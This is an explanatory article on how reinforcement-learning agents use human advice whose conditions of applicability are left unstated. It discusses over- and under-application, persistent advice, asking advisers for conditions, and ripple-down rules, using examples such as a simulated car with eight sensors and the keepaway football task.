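# Learning from human advice whose conditions of applicability are unknown

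## Advice that comes without its condition

Learning from human advice is a field of artificial intelligence in which a person helps a program learn a task by telling it what to do or by judging what it has just done. *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2021) surveys the field and defines advice as a teaching signal that the teacher can communicate "without executing the task". This definition excludes demonstration, in which the teacher performs the task for the program to learn from. The adviser is the person who gives the advice, or a program that stands in for that person in an experiment.

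Advice is quick to give, largely because people leave out the conditions under which it applies. A driving instructor who says "turn right" does not add at which other junctions, at what speeds and in what traffic a right turn would also be correct. A human pupil usually infers these conditions well enough that neither of them notices the omission. A program that stores the instruction for later use has to infer them too. If it applies the instruction too broadly, it will turn right where doing so causes harm, and if it applies it too narrowly, the instructor will have to repeat the advice.

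### A car with eight sensors

Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, a family of methods by which a program (the agent) learns a task by trial and error. At each step, the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy, and its goal is to learn a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the long run. Many agents do this by estimating action values. An action's value in a given state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less. Once it has good estimates, the agent only has to pick the action with the highest value. Learning them may take a very large number of attempts, which is why a person's advice can save so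 much time.

Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), for example, trained a simulated car in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. The car is surrounded by eight collision sensors, each of which detects only whether something occupies its position, with no measure of distance. The state consists of these eight readings and the car's speed, which takes nine values from 1 to 5 metres per second, so there are 256 × 9 = 2,304 states. The car has five actions (speed up, slow down, turn five degrees left, turn five degrees right, do nothing), which makes 11,520 state-action pairs. At every step the reward equals the car's speed, and each collision carries a penalty of 100. The agent has no information about where it is on the map or where its sensors sit on its body.

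Now suppose that an adviser is watching, something appears on the car's left, and the adviser says "turn right".

### Two parts of a piece of advice

Bignold and colleagues write this piece of advice as the rule "if there is an obstacle on the left, then turn right". The first half is the condition of applicability, or condition for short, which is the set of states in which the recommendation in the second half holds. The adviser in the example gave only the recommendation. Bignold and colleagues suggest that the condition could come directly from the user, or from an aid such as case-based reasoning, which compares new situations with stored ones. Judgements have the same two parts. An adviser who says "well done" after a right turn doesn't specify in which other states a right turn would earn the same praise.

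Najar and Chetouani draw a closely related distinction between general and contextual advice. General advice, such as an if-then rule, contains everything the agent needs to use it, and the adviser can give it before training begins. Contextual advice, such as "turn right" or "well done", depends on the state in which the adviser gives it. Part of the information is implicit, and the agent must infer it from the context.

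An agent has to infer more from advice if it will reuse the advice later. It can obey "turn right" immediately by assuming only that the adviser means the present state, which is nearly always a safe assumption. But to apply the advice again next week, it needs to know which features of that state prompted the adviser to speak. The adviser may have been responding to the obstacle on the left, the free space on the right, the car's speed, or all three.

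Advisers seem to prefer giving advice about the situation at hand. *Flexibly Instructable Agents* (Huffman and Laird, 1995) reports an analysis of one record of a student learning to use a flight simulator. Of the instructor's 508 instructions, 119 (23%) concerned a hypothetical situation, which the instructor had to describe. The other 389 applied to whatever was happening at the time. One student on one simulator is thin evidence for a general proportion, but Huffman and Laird's explanation would apply almost anywhere. An instructor who comments on the current case doesn't have to work out a procedure that covers every contingency. Advice is therefore easy to give because its condition can be left out, and a method that insists on full conditions loses part of what made advice attractive. Without those conditions, the agent has to learn something general from an instruction about something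 specific, which Huffman and Laird call the transfer problem.

Even instructions that describe their situation do so only partially. One of Huffman and Laird's examples is a cookbook instruction that applies "when using chocolate chips". The reader has to infer that this means using them in this recipe, at this stage. Najar and Chetouani's term "self-sufficient" is therefore best read as a matter of degree.

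### An old problem in advice taking

The idea of a program that takes advice is almost as old as artificial intelligence. John McCarthy proposed one, the Advice Taker, in "Programs with common sense", a paper he presented at a symposium in Teddington, England, in November 1958. McCarthy and Minsky described it in an MIT progress report as a system for instructing a computer in declarative as well as imperative sentences. A declarative sentence such as "an obstacle on the left calls for a right turn" includes the condition for turning, so the computer can apply it again, whereas an imperative such as "turn right" is finished once the computer has obeyed it.

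Hayes-Roth and colleagues later developed the idea into a general framework and built what Najar and Chetouani describe as the first working advice-taking system, for a card-playing agent. The framework has five steps. The agent requests or receives the advice, converts it into an internal representation, converts that into a usable form, integrates the result with what it already knows, and judges the value of the advice. A missing condition first matters at the third step, which is called operationalization. "Turn right" passes through the first two steps easily because the car has an action that matches it. At the third step, the agent needs something it can execute at any later moment, which means a test on the state and an action to take when the state passes the test, but the adviser supplied only the action.

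If an agent goes ahead without the test, problems can arise in the remaining steps. *Automated Advice Taking*, a set of university lecture notes, warns that new knowledge can contradict old knowledge at the integration step. "Turn right" and "turn left" contradict each other when stored without their conditions, but with the conditions attached they may never apply in the same state. At the last step, a bad result could mean either that the recommendation was wrong or that the agent used a good one in the wrong place. Najar and Chetouani observe that existing methods often merge the last three steps into a single process, which they call shaping. Merging them is efficient, but it leaves no separate point at which anyone has to identify the condition.

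### How many conditions fit one occasion

Even a clever agent cannot infer the condition from the state in which the adviser spoke. The car example is small enough to show why by counting. Ignoring speed, suppose that when the adviser said "turn right", the left sensor detected an obstacle and the other seven detected none.

The simplest sort of condition is a conjunction, a list of readings that must all be present together. For each of the eight sensors, the condition either requires the reading that sensor gave when the advice was given or ignores the sensor. That makes 2⁸ = 256 candidates, all of which fit the occasion. They range from requiring all eight readings, which confines the advice to that exact pattern, to ignoring all eight, which makes the car always turn right. Other candidates include "the left sensor detects something", "the right sensor does not detect something", and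 the two combined. A person would reject "always turn right" at once and would have a fair idea about the rest, because a person knows what cars and obstacles are. The agent has only eight yes/no readings and does not know which side of the car any of them comes from.

The real condition may not be on the list. In Bignold and colleagues' experiment, the program that advised the car had a rule to turn right if the left sensor *or* the close left-front sensor detects something. No conjunction can express that "or". To be sure of including the right answer, the agent would have to allow any set of the 256 sensor patterns as a possible condition. The set must include the pattern present when the adviser spoke, and it may include or omit each of the other 255, so 2²⁵⁵ sets (about 6 × 10⁷⁶) are consistent with the advice.

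How the sets divide is a bigger problem than how many there are. For any pattern the adviser has not yet settled, exactly half of the 2²⁵⁵ sets contain it and half do not, so an agent that gives every set equal weight has no reason to favour either possibility. Once the adviser settles that pattern, the number of sets halves, and the remaining sets again split evenly over each unsettled pattern. This continues until the adviser has settled all 256 patterns one by one, so the agent ends up with a complete list without having generalised from any of the advice.

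The result is different if the agent considers only conjunctions. A pattern that differs from the original in one sensor satisfies 128 of the 256 candidates, one that differs in two sensors satisfies 64, and one that differs in all eight satisfies only the candidate that ignores every sensor. With equal weights, the agent is therefore more inclined to use the advice the more closely a state resembles the original. This inclination comes from the decision to consider only conjunctions, and no observation supports it, though it may well be sensible. Preferring some candidates over others that fit the data equally well is a bias in the technical sense, and this one has already ruled out the rule that the advising program used.

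Further advice helps an agent that has accepted a bias. If the adviser says "turn right" again when the close left-front sensor also detects something, that rules out the 128 conjunctions that require that sensor to be clear. If the adviser then says that the advice does not hold when the right sensor detects something too, that rules out every remaining conjunction that ignores the right sensor, leaving 64. Remarks of the second kind are very useful, but an adviser who only recommends actions never makes them. The agent cannot treat silence as a substitute. The "realistic" advisers that Bignold and colleagues modelled on a trial with people recommend an action on about 47% of steps, and their silence on the rest does not mean that earlier advice has ceased to hold.

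Every method therefore needs either a further source of information or a bias. The adviser can state the condition, or say what distinguishes states where the advice holds from states where it does not. The agent can assume that similar states call for the same action, or derive the condition from things it already knows. The two can also work out the condition in conversation. Some of these approaches take the adviser's time and others risk a wrong assumption, and much of the disagreement between their proponents is about which is worse.

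### Over-application and under-application

An agent can get the condition wrong in two ways. Let C be the true condition and Ĉ the one the agent uses. Over-application is using advice in a state inside Ĉ but outside C. Under-application is failing to use advice in a state inside C but outside Ĉ.

Suppose the true condition for "turn right" is that the left sensor detects something and the right sensor does not, but the agent has stored only the first half. Bignold and colleagues' map has narrow corridors. In one of them both sensors detect a wall, so the agent applies its advice, and the car turns into the right-hand wall and loses 100 points. This is over-application. Now suppose the agent has instead stored the exact state, with all eight readings and a speed of 2 metres per second, and it meets the same obstacle at 2.5. The stored state does not match, so the agent falls back on its own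 policy, which early in training is hardly better than guessing. This is under-application, and an agent that looks up advice by exact state does it constantly, because each piece of advice covers only one of 2,304 states.

Over-applying advice can do more harm than under-applying it, because it can lead an agent into a mistake that it would not have made without advice. Under-application leaves the agent, in that state, about where it would be without advice, and mostly burdens the adviser, who has to repeat the advice. Under-application is also harder to notice because it causes no obvious failure.

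Without new information, an agent can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. The same trade-off appears in language models. In *RLVF*, Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss". They found that models given such a sentence in their prompt also obeyed it where it was irrelevant, even though the sentence states when it applies. To measure this, they distinguished prompts inside the scope of the feedback, prompts outside it, and "near-scope" prompts, which resemble the first group without belonging to it. If the feedback is to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone, a request for a queue class in Python is in scope, a question about the Haitian revolution is out of scope, and the question whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing is near-scope. Among the existing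 methods they tested, the better a method made the model follow the feedback in scope, the more it changed the model's behaviour out of scope.

The "true condition" of a recommendation could mean the states where the recommended action has the highest action value under the best possible policy, or the states where the adviser, on reflection, would stand by the recommendation. These standards can differ, as they do in Bignold and colleagues' car experiment. The advising program is designed only to avoid collisions, but the reward also depends on speed, and sometimes the car gets more reward by staying close to an obstacle and keeping its speed up. Bignold and colleagues count the advice as incorrect in such states, which is the first standard. By the second, it would be good advice from a cautious adviser. The choice of standard matters for any method meant to correct a condition, because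 rewards are evidence about the first, while the adviser's answers are primarily evidence about the second.

### Why the problem begins when the agent keeps the advice

An unstated condition matters little if the agent forgets advice as soon as it has used it, as most agents do. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021), a review of assisted learning, distinguishes agents that retain advice for later decisions from agents that discard it after use. When the agent discards advice, the adviser judges when it applies, waiting for a state in which "turn right" is correct and saying it then. The agent follows the advice once and never has to work out where else it holds.

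An agent that discards advice after using it needs the same advice repeatedly. On mountain car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, Bignold and colleagues' realistic adviser made an average of 134,590 recommendations per experiment to an agent that forgot them, and 255 to an agent that kept them. Part of that gap comes from the experiment's design, since the adviser could not repeat itself to the second agent. Still, no person will repeat advice a hundred thousand times. The obvious remedy is persistent advice, which the agent stores and may use again, but the agent then needs a condition for when to apply it. Storing advice under the exact state also sets a condition, the narrowest possible, because the advice then applies only in that state.

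The agent must also be able to ignore stored advice. Bignold and colleagues note that human advice is rarely fully accurate, with causes that include negligence, misunderstanding, delay, malice and noise. A wrong condition is another cause, because it leads the agent to apply correct advice in states where that advice is incorrect. An agent that always follows its stored advice never tries the alternatives in those states, so it never discovers the error. To know for certain which advice to discard, it would need a full solution to the task, and then it would have no need to learn. Bignold and colleagues therefore let all stored advice lapse over time, including the good advice.

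The technique is probabilistic policy reuse, which they take from earlier work by Fernández and Veloso. The agent follows stored advice with a probability that falls over time, so that its own policy gradually takes over. Each step goes like this:

1. If the adviser recommends an action now, the agent takes it and stores the advice.
2. If the adviser is silent but stored advice covers the present state, the agent follows that advice with probability *p*.
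3. Otherwise the agent does what it would have done without an adviser. Usually it takes the action with the highest action value, and occasionally it takes a random one in order to explore.

In Bignold and colleagues' experiments, *p* starts at 80% and falls by 5% with each episode (one full run of the task). If it falls by five percentage points each time, the agent stops using stored advice after 16 episodes, whereas if it falls by 5% of its current value, *p* is still about 35% at that point. The first reading better fits their description of an agent that ends up relying only on its default strategy.

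This schedule does not change the stored condition. The agent that turned right in the corridor still stores "left sensor detects something" but acts on it less often, even out in the open, where the advice was right. The speed of the decay therefore determines how long both the help and the harm last, and researchers have not settled on a value. In *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, Liang and Cruz (2026) keep the initial 80% but slow the decay so that their agent can use advice for longer. An earlier method sorted a household robot's camera images into just four groups and reused advice anywhere within a group. Liang and Cruz warn that such coarse groups may combine dissimilar states, causing the robot to repeat the same advice in states that call for different behaviour.

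## Asking the adviser to state the condition

The most direct way to find a missing condition is to ask the adviser, who knows what the advice was for. The agent cannot work that out from eight sensor readings. If a driving instructor adds "if there is an obstacle on the left" to "turn right", the agent can tell whether the advice applies to each of the simulated car's 256 sensor patterns. Half of those patterns have something at the left sensor, and each pattern can occur at nine speeds, so the rule covers 1,152 of the car's 2,304 states. An agent that stores advice under the exact state would need a separate piece of advice for each of those 1,152 states.

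The adviser can also read a stated rule and correct it. If the car turns into the right-hand wall of a corridor, the adviser can add "and nothing on the right" to the rule, which reduces the number of states it covers to 576. The car can learn this without crashing repeatedly, and without anyone assuming that similar states call for similar actions.

Stating advice in general terms isn't enough to get these benefits. Najar and Chetouani also count step-by-step plans as general advice, but in a plan such as a list of menu items to click in order, each step applies only at the moment the previous one is complete. The if-then rule is the form in which the adviser says when to act.

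Asking the adviser to state the condition works only if people can say when their advice holds and a program can turn their answer into a test on the agent's state. Researchers have studied how to translate the answers far more than whether people can give them.

### From a sentence to a test on the state

*Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice* (Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues, 2004) is an early attempt at the whole process, in simulated football. It uses a training game called keepaway, in which three keepers try to keep the ball from two takers on a field 20 metres square. The keeper with the ball either holds it or passes to a teammate. An episode ends when the takers win the ball or it leaves the field, and the keepers earn a fixed reward for every time step until then.

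The advice had to end up in CLang, a formal language in which teams at the RoboCup robot football competition write instructions for players. Kuhlmann and colleagues took 500 CLang statements that several teams had produced in 2003 and wrote English versions of them, which gave them pairs for training and testing a translator. Their simplest translator replaces phrases with pieces of CLang, starting with the smallest. It handles "If player 2 has the ball, player 2 should pass to player 10" as follows:

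1. "Player 2 has the ball" matches a known pattern and becomes a condition, a test of who has the ball.
2. "Pass to player 10" matches another pattern and becomes an action.
3. "Player 2 should", followed by an action, becomes a directive, which assigns the action to a player.
4. "If", followed by a condition and a directive, becomes a complete rule.

A learning program derived such patterns from annotated sentences. For new sentences, it produced a completely correct translation about a third of the time and a mostly correct one in most other cases. A mostly correct translation can still mislead the agent, because a translation that drops half of a condition may be a valid rule, which the agent will follow.

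Some English advice also has no "if". One example is "No one pass to the goalie", whose CLang version begins with the condition that our side has the ball. Whoever wrote the pair had to state a condition because the formal language has a slot for one. This condition does no harm, since nobody can pass without the ball. With other advice, the added condition would determine the situations in which the agent uses the advice.

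Translation is probably the most dated part of this work, since language models now handle such sentences without hand-built patterns. But an agent can still over-apply advice after receiving a clear condition, as Stephan and colleagues' results showed.

### "Near", "fast" and "open"

People often state conditions in words that don't match anything a sensor measures. Kuhlmann and colleagues saw that keepers early in training passed too often, when the takers were still too far away to threaten them. Their Hold Advice rule tells a keeper to hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres. A coach would say "too far away to be a threat", and someone had to choose the figure of 8 metres. Their Lane Advice rule tells a keeper to pass to a teammate when the passing lane is "open". They counted a lane as open if there were no opponents inside a triangle with its point at the keeper and the middle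 of its base at the teammate. They describe the rules as first thoughts that they had not engineered for best performance, so the results don't show whether 7 or 10 metres would have worked better.

A programmer can also define such words in advance, so that the adviser never has to think about numbers. Maclin and Shavlik did this in an advice language for a video game. *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)* (Nandivada, 2000), a set of lecture slides on their work, reproduces a rule that sends the agent east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. The agent divides its surroundings into sectors and measures how much of each sector every type of object fills, so "near" has to stand for some set of those measurements. The language also accepts previously defined terms, and another sample rule tests whether the agent is "Surrounded".

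Predefined words are convenient, but the adviser and the programmer may mean different things by "near" without either noticing. The advice still helped. According to Nandivada, agents without advice averaged a total reward of 1.32 after 3,000 episodes, while agents that received one of four sets of advice after 1,000 episodes and trained for 2,000 more averaged between 1.72 and 2.01. Those gains include the effect of refining the advice, because the program in *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996) adjusts it through later reinforcement learning.

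Even a vague condition often leaves the agent with few possibilities to consider. Suppose the adviser tells the simulated car "if you are going fast, slow down". The adviser has named the feature that matters, so the agent only has to find the threshold. With nine speeds, there are eight places to draw the line between slow and fast. Moving the line by one place adds 256 states to the condition or removes 256, so a bad choice matters. But the agent has only eight candidates to choose from, compared with the 2²⁵⁵ sets of sensor patterns that were consistent with "turn right" with no condition attached.

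### Conditions that the agent cannot check

Sometimes none of the agent's features corresponds to the adviser's word. Kuhlmann and colleagues' keepers learned from 13 distances and angles between players or between a player and the centre of the field. These numbers stay the same if the whole arrangement of players rotates about the centre, so a keeper cannot tell from them which quarter of the field a teammate is in. Under Quadrant Advice, a keeper should pass to a teammate in a different quarter if that quarter contains no opponents. Under Edge Advice, it should not pass when both players are in the same 5-metre strip along the side of the field. Neither condition can be written exactly in terms of the 13 numbers.

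The researchers got around this by adding a separate component, the advice unit, which has access to the full state of the simulated match and checks each rule's condition there. If the condition holds, the unit assigns +2.0 to an action that the rule recommends, or -2.0 to one that it advises against, and the keeper adds these adjustments to the action values it has learned. An adviser can therefore use terms that the learner doesn't have, as long as the information exists somewhere in the system.

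That last requirement is easy to meet in a simulator, but the car with eight sensors cannot measure distance, so no advice unit could check "if the wall is less than half a metre away". The designer could fit another sensor, or the adviser could settle for a substitute such as "if the close left-front sensor detects something". A substitute changes the condition, and the adviser should know this.

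The agent may also have a feature for the condition but compute it unreliably. Players in the RoboCup simulator normally see only a 90-degree cone. Kuhlmann and colleagues gave theirs all-round vision so that the advice unit would always evaluate conditions accurately. With the normal view, a test for "no opponents within 8 metres" could succeed because the opponents were behind the keeper, and the agent would then apply the rule too often even though its condition was correct.

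With accurate vision, simple stated rules were worth having. Kuhlmann and colleagues compared five training runs for each rule with five runs without advice:

- Keepers with Hold Advice consistently kept the ball for longer, although they did not learn any faster.
- Quadrant Advice had much the same effect.
- Lane Advice helped less.
- Edge Advice brought no consistent benefit, though it seems to have helped in one run.

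The experiment used only five runs per rule. The researchers also wrote the rules themselves in the formal language, so they did not test how well ordinary users would have done.

When the researchers switched on two or more rules together, the keepers typically still did better than with no advice, but worse than with a single rule. Kuhlmann and colleagues suggest that rules recommending different actions applied at the same moment and cancelled each other out. For example, when the takers are far away, no opponent is within 8 metres and the passing lane is probably open, so Hold Advice adds 2.0 to holding and Lane Advice adds 2.0 to passing. Each rule is sensible alone, but a coach who gave both would presumably have meant one to give way. That exception is part of the rule's condition, and people may not think to mention it until they see the rules conflict.

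### Advice about part of the problem, with a degree of doubt

An adviser who has to state a condition may know it for some situations and only suspect it for others. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, let the adviser skip parts of the problem and state how uncertain they are about the rest. They intend the method for software engineering, where an agent learns long sequences of automated changes to a design model. They tested it on a much simpler task, in which a vehicle crosses a frozen lake of 12 × 12 cells, a fifth of them holes. Falling into a hole ends the episode with no reward, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1.

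The adviser scores individual cells from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good) instead of writing if-then rules. The program works out the condition from the layout of the lake. Each piece of advice applies in the cells next to the scored cell, and only to the move that leads into it. This makes the condition unambiguous but very narrow. A warning about one hole affects at most four cells and gives the agent no information about other holes.

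To combine the advice with the agent's own policy, Dagenais and David use subjective logic, a formalism that separates disbelief in a claim from plain lack of evidence. An opinion consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1, together with a base rate, which is the probability in the absence of evidence. On a scale of *n* scores, the *j*-th lowest score gives

*b* = (*j* − 1)/(*n* − 1) × (1 − *u*) and *d* = (*n* − *j*)/(*n* − 1) × (1 − *u*).

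With five scores, a "very good" cell and an uncertainty of 0.5 give a belief of 0.5 and a disbelief of 0. The remaining 0.5 is uncertainty. The program then fuses this opinion with the agent's policy, which counts as an opinion with no uncertainty. If the policy gives a move the probability *p*, the fusion formulas reduce to a new value of

*p*(*b* + *u*) / (1 − *pd* − (1 − *p*)*b*),

after which the program rescales the four moves so that their probabilities again add up to 1. Every move starts at 0.25. Advice that a cell is very good raises the move into it to about 0.57 if the adviser is certain, to 0.35 at an uncertainty of 0.5, and to only 0.28 at 0.8. Advice that a cell is very bad lowers the move to zero if the adviser is certain and to 0.16 at an uncertainty of 0.5.

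Each agent received all its advice before training and then ran for 10,000 episodes, so the most it could earn was 10,000. The adviser was either a program that knew the whole map or one of the two researchers, who also had full information. The program advised on every cell or only on the holes and the goal (20% of cells), and the researcher advised on 10% or 5% of cells. These are the total rewards, averaged over 30 runs:

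| Uncertainty | Program, all cells | Program, holes and goal | Person, 10% of cells | Person, 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 9,900 | 9,915 | 9,768 | 8,051 |
| 0.2 | 9,686 | 8,949 | 8,538 | 5,288 |
| 0.4 | 7,974 | 5,216 | 6,121 | 2,135 |
| 0.6 | 5,094 | 2,178 | 3,489 | 2,247 |
| 0.8 | 1,503 | 524 | 1,126 | 1,109 |

An agent without advice earned 698, and one that moved at random earned 0.03. When advice was given full weight, an agent advised by a person on about 14 of the 144 cells earned nearly as much as one advised by a program on all of them, so incomplete advice is worth having on this task. At an uncertainty of 0.6 or more, however, Dagenais and David found no statistically significant difference between agents with and without advice, although most of the averages were still higher with advice.

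The table is weaker evidence for asking advisers how certain they are. Dagenais and David set the uncertainty themselves, at the same level for every piece of advice in a run, and both advisers knew the map. Raising the uncertainty only made the agent pay less attention to well-informed advice, so the fall in rewards is unsurprising. Stated doubt would help when some of the advice is wrong and the adviser is less certain about the wrong parts, but the experiment did not test such a case.

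Dagenais and David allow an adviser to set the uncertainty by hand, but they note that it can be hard to quantify and recommend calculating it instead. They suggest increasing uncertainty with distance from the adviser's own position, on the assumption that people know their surroundings best. This is a different sort of condition, since it describes where the adviser is reliable. It would miss another case they mention, an adviser who recognises holes well but not goals, because that adviser's reliability depends on the subject of the advice and has little to do with distance.

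### What people say when they explain a task

In the studies described so far, the advisers were researchers or programs. For *Learning From Explanations Using Sentiment and Advice in RL*, Krening, Harrison and colleagues (2017) collected explanations from five people of a version of the video game *Mario Bros.*, where the player runs to the right, collects coins and avoids enemies and chasms. Each person first played at least one level at each of three difficulties, so that all five had met the same objects. The researcher then asked them to explain the game to someone who knew nothing about it, and let them talk until they had finished.

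None of the five advisers gave numbers for distance, relative position or speed. They spoke about objects, as in "jump on enemies". This advice implies one condition, that an enemy is present, but doesn't specify how close the enemy should be or how fast Mario should be moving. An agent that jumped whenever an enemy appeared on the screen would usually miss.

Participants left out other parts of the condition because these seemed too obvious. Almost nobody explained how to deal with steps. Several gave advice from similar games, most often about using tunnels to reach secret levels, which did not exist in this version. They had not checked that the advice still held, a mistake that stating the condition should prevent.

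The participant with the least video game experience gave the most detail, while the one with the most experience gave the least and assumed that the learner already knew a great deal. This could be chance, since there was only one person at each extreme. If the pattern holds more widely, it would make conditions harder to collect from experts, because the people whose advice is most valuable would leave out the most.

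Krening and colleagues conclude that agents need to learn from explanations that lack detailed state information, and consider it unrealistic to expect people to provide such detail. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second because it shows only what five people volunteered. Nobody asked them how close an enemy has to be before Mario should jump. If someone had, they might have given a useful answer, perhaps by pointing at the screen.

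Many of the advisers also gave reasons without being asked, for example that Mario should jump on an enemy so as not to lose a life. This fits the idea that advisers know the purpose of their advice, even when they don't spell out its limits. Krening and colleagues used sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive or negative, to separate advice about what to do from warnings about what to avoid. But in the free explanations, only 47% of the sentences it classified as negative were really warnings. One cause was that people mentioned bad consequences while giving positive advice, so explaining the purpose of a recommendation could cause it to be classified as a warning.

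### A trial of recommendations

Advice that people give in the moment also has problems. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) recruited 20 university students with no machine learning experience to train an agent on mountain car, the valley-climbing task. Ten gave evaluative advice, approving or disapproving of the agent's last action. The other ten gave informative advice, telling the agent to accelerate left or right next. Everyone had half a second per step to press a key, but could adjust that time or do nothing. Each person trained the agent for one episode and stopped when they thought it had learned or when they no longer wanted to continue.

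The students who recommended actions were almost twice as accurate as those who judged them, where accuracy is the share of key presses that matched the best action for the state. They also gave advice on more than twice as many steps. Differences in episode length could explain part of this second gap, so Bignold and colleagues also compared the share of steps on which people gave advice. This share was almost twice as high for recommendations, but the difference was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.11). The researchers accept it because they set their threshold at 0.1146, citing the small sample. That threshold is also the *p*-value of one of their own comparisons, so only the difference in accuracy is secure.

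In the evaluative group, an average of 66% of judgements were positive, and every participant approved more often than they disapproved. Earlier researchers had found the same bias. This bias makes a condition harder to find, because an agent learns from disapproval where an action stops being right.

The trial measured recommended actions and did not ask the students to state a condition, but its errors are still relevant. Before the trial, the researchers had explained the solution, which is to accelerate in whichever direction the car is already moving. The informative group's mistakes were concentrated in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. Bignold and colleagues think the students knew what to do but pressed the key too late, so a correct recommendation reached the agent in the next state, where its condition no longer held. They suspect the same delay hurt the evaluative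 group more, because an untrained agent often does something different on the next step, and the judgement is then applied to the wrong action.

This is a reason to ask for rules. "Accelerate right when you are moving right, and left when you are moving left" covers nearly all of the 400 states into which the researchers divided the task, and nobody has to deliver it within half a second. A student who had just heard the explanation could probably have written the rule down. The trial doesn't show whether the students would have found the rule by themselves, or stated it correctly if they had learned it only by practice.

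### Questions that are easier to answer

Someone who favours asking can accept most of these findings but attribute them to how the questions were worded. A request like "Explain this game to me" makes it easy to leave things out, while a structured prompt gives people a blank to fill in. Krening and colleagues tried two structured prompts. They first asked each participant to complete the sentence "When Mario encounters an object, he should do this action" for every object they could remember. Only four of the 44 sentences collected were warnings, so participants kept closely to the prompt's positive form. They had more trouble keeping to one action per object and often described a sequence, such as speeding up and then jumping over a chasm.

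The second prompt was a survey with pictures of the objects and a list of possible actions. Every participant gave advice about every object, including objects they had not met while playing, although the researchers had told them they could skip some. People evidently don't like to leave blanks, so a form that asked for a distance in every rule would probably get one, whether or not the person had any idea of the right figure. The agent could not tell a considered 8 metres from an invented one. Krening and colleagues also found that a format that demands too much mental effort produces worse advice.

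The choice of vocabulary is part of that effort. The least experienced participant sometimes described an action correctly in English but then named the wrong key, because the letters on the keyboard lacked the meaning that a word like "jump" had for them. Dagenais and David draw a similar lesson about their scale from −2 to +2, and would like future advisers to use words from the advisers' own field, such as "hazardous". Such words are easier to use correctly, but someone must again decide what they mean in terms of the agent's state.

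Asking the adviser for only part of the condition avoids both leaving a blank that people feel obliged to fill and requesting a number they don't have. Krening and colleagues' own agent needs only the object to be named, so "jump on enemies" initially applies wherever an enemy may be. For each new position of the enemy relative to Mario, the agent follows the advice a set number of times (25 in one of their examples), then relies on what it has learned from the rewards. It can therefore learn at what distance to jump without the adviser specifying it. This method deliberately over-applies the advice, since the agent may jump up to the set number of times in every position where jumping is a mistake. Such mistakes do little harm in a video game but might be unacceptable on a road.

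An interviewer can also ask the adviser to judge concrete examples. A person who cannot say how near is too near may easily say "jump now" of one picture and "not yet" of another. The interviewer can then ask what differs between the two pictures, which is a much narrower question than when the advice holds in general.

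## Ripple-down rules: asking what separates two cases

Ripple-down rules are a method for building a program's knowledge one correction at a time. When the program gets a case wrong, a person compares it with an earlier case where the same conclusion was right and picks out the difference that matters. That difference becomes the condition of a new rule. The person doesn't have to work out in advance everywhere that a piece of advice holds, and the inventors of the method doubted that anyone could.

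### Experts justify their conclusions

The method came out of hospital laboratories. In the 1980s, researchers at the Garvan Institute in Sydney maintained GARVAN-ES1, an expert system (a program that applies rules obtained from human specialists). It added clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports to help their general practitioners. At the time, a knowledge engineer usually interviewed the specialists and turned their answers into rules before the program went into use. GARVAN-ES1 reached routine use, but its rules then needed continual repair. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, traces the method to the frustration of the engineers and pathologists who had to repair them.

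Compton and Jansen set out the theory behind the method in *A philosophical basis for knowledge acquisition* (1989). In Richards's summary, they argue that experts justify a conclusion in a particular context and never explain how they reached it. A driving instructor might justify "turn right" to one pupil by pointing to the obstacle on the left, and to another, who would have braked, by pointing to the clear road on the right. The instructor gives both reasons honestly, but neither is the full condition for turning right.

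If this is right, a condition that an expert states in an interview is a justification made up for the interviewer, and it may well fail on later cases. It would be better to collect the justification when the expert is correcting a mistake on a real case, and to use it only in the context where it arose.

The strong form of the argument is that the expert has no general condition to report, and the weaker form is that people are better at judging cases than at describing them in general. Kang, Preston and Compton make both claims in *Simulated Expert Evaluation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*. The method needs only the weaker claim, which fits the *Mario* players who left every distance out of their explanations. The stronger claim belongs to a view called situated cognition. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* lists ripple-down rules among the tools that respond to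 this view, and notes that an experiment is still needed to show how well they do so. A program's success in a hospital would not settle whether the stronger claim is true, because we would expect that success under either claim.

### Two corrections to the car's advice

Bignold and colleagues adapted the method to reinforcement learning. The agent keeps its advice in a tree of rules, separate from its action values. At the top is a rule whose condition is always true and which recommends nothing. Each rule can have one "true" child and one "false" child. A correction goes like this:

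1. The current state starts at the top of the tree. At each rule it moves to the true child if the condition holds and to the false child if it doesn't, until there is no child to move to. The last rule whose condition held supplies the recommendation.
2. The adviser sees the state and the action that the agent intends to take. If the adviser agrees or is away, the agent carries on.
3. If the adviser disagrees, the agent shows the cornerstone case, which is the state in which the adviser originally recommended this action, and lists the differences between the two states.
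4. The adviser recommends another action and chooses the differences that justify it.
5. The agent attaches the new rule to the last rule that the state reached, as a true child if that rule's condition held and as a false child otherwise. It stores the current state as the new rule's cornerstone case.

Suppose the simulated car is moving at 2 metres per second and only its left sensor detects anything. The adviser's first piece of advice is "if the left sensor detects something, turn right", which becomes rule 1.

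Later the car enters a corridor at 3 metres per second, and both the left and right sensors detect a wall. The state satisfies rule 1, so the agent is about to turn right. The adviser objects. The agent shows the cornerstone case and lists two differences: the right sensor now detects something, and the car is going faster. The adviser chooses the first and says "slow down". Rule 1's condition held, so the new rule becomes its true child, an exception to rule 1.

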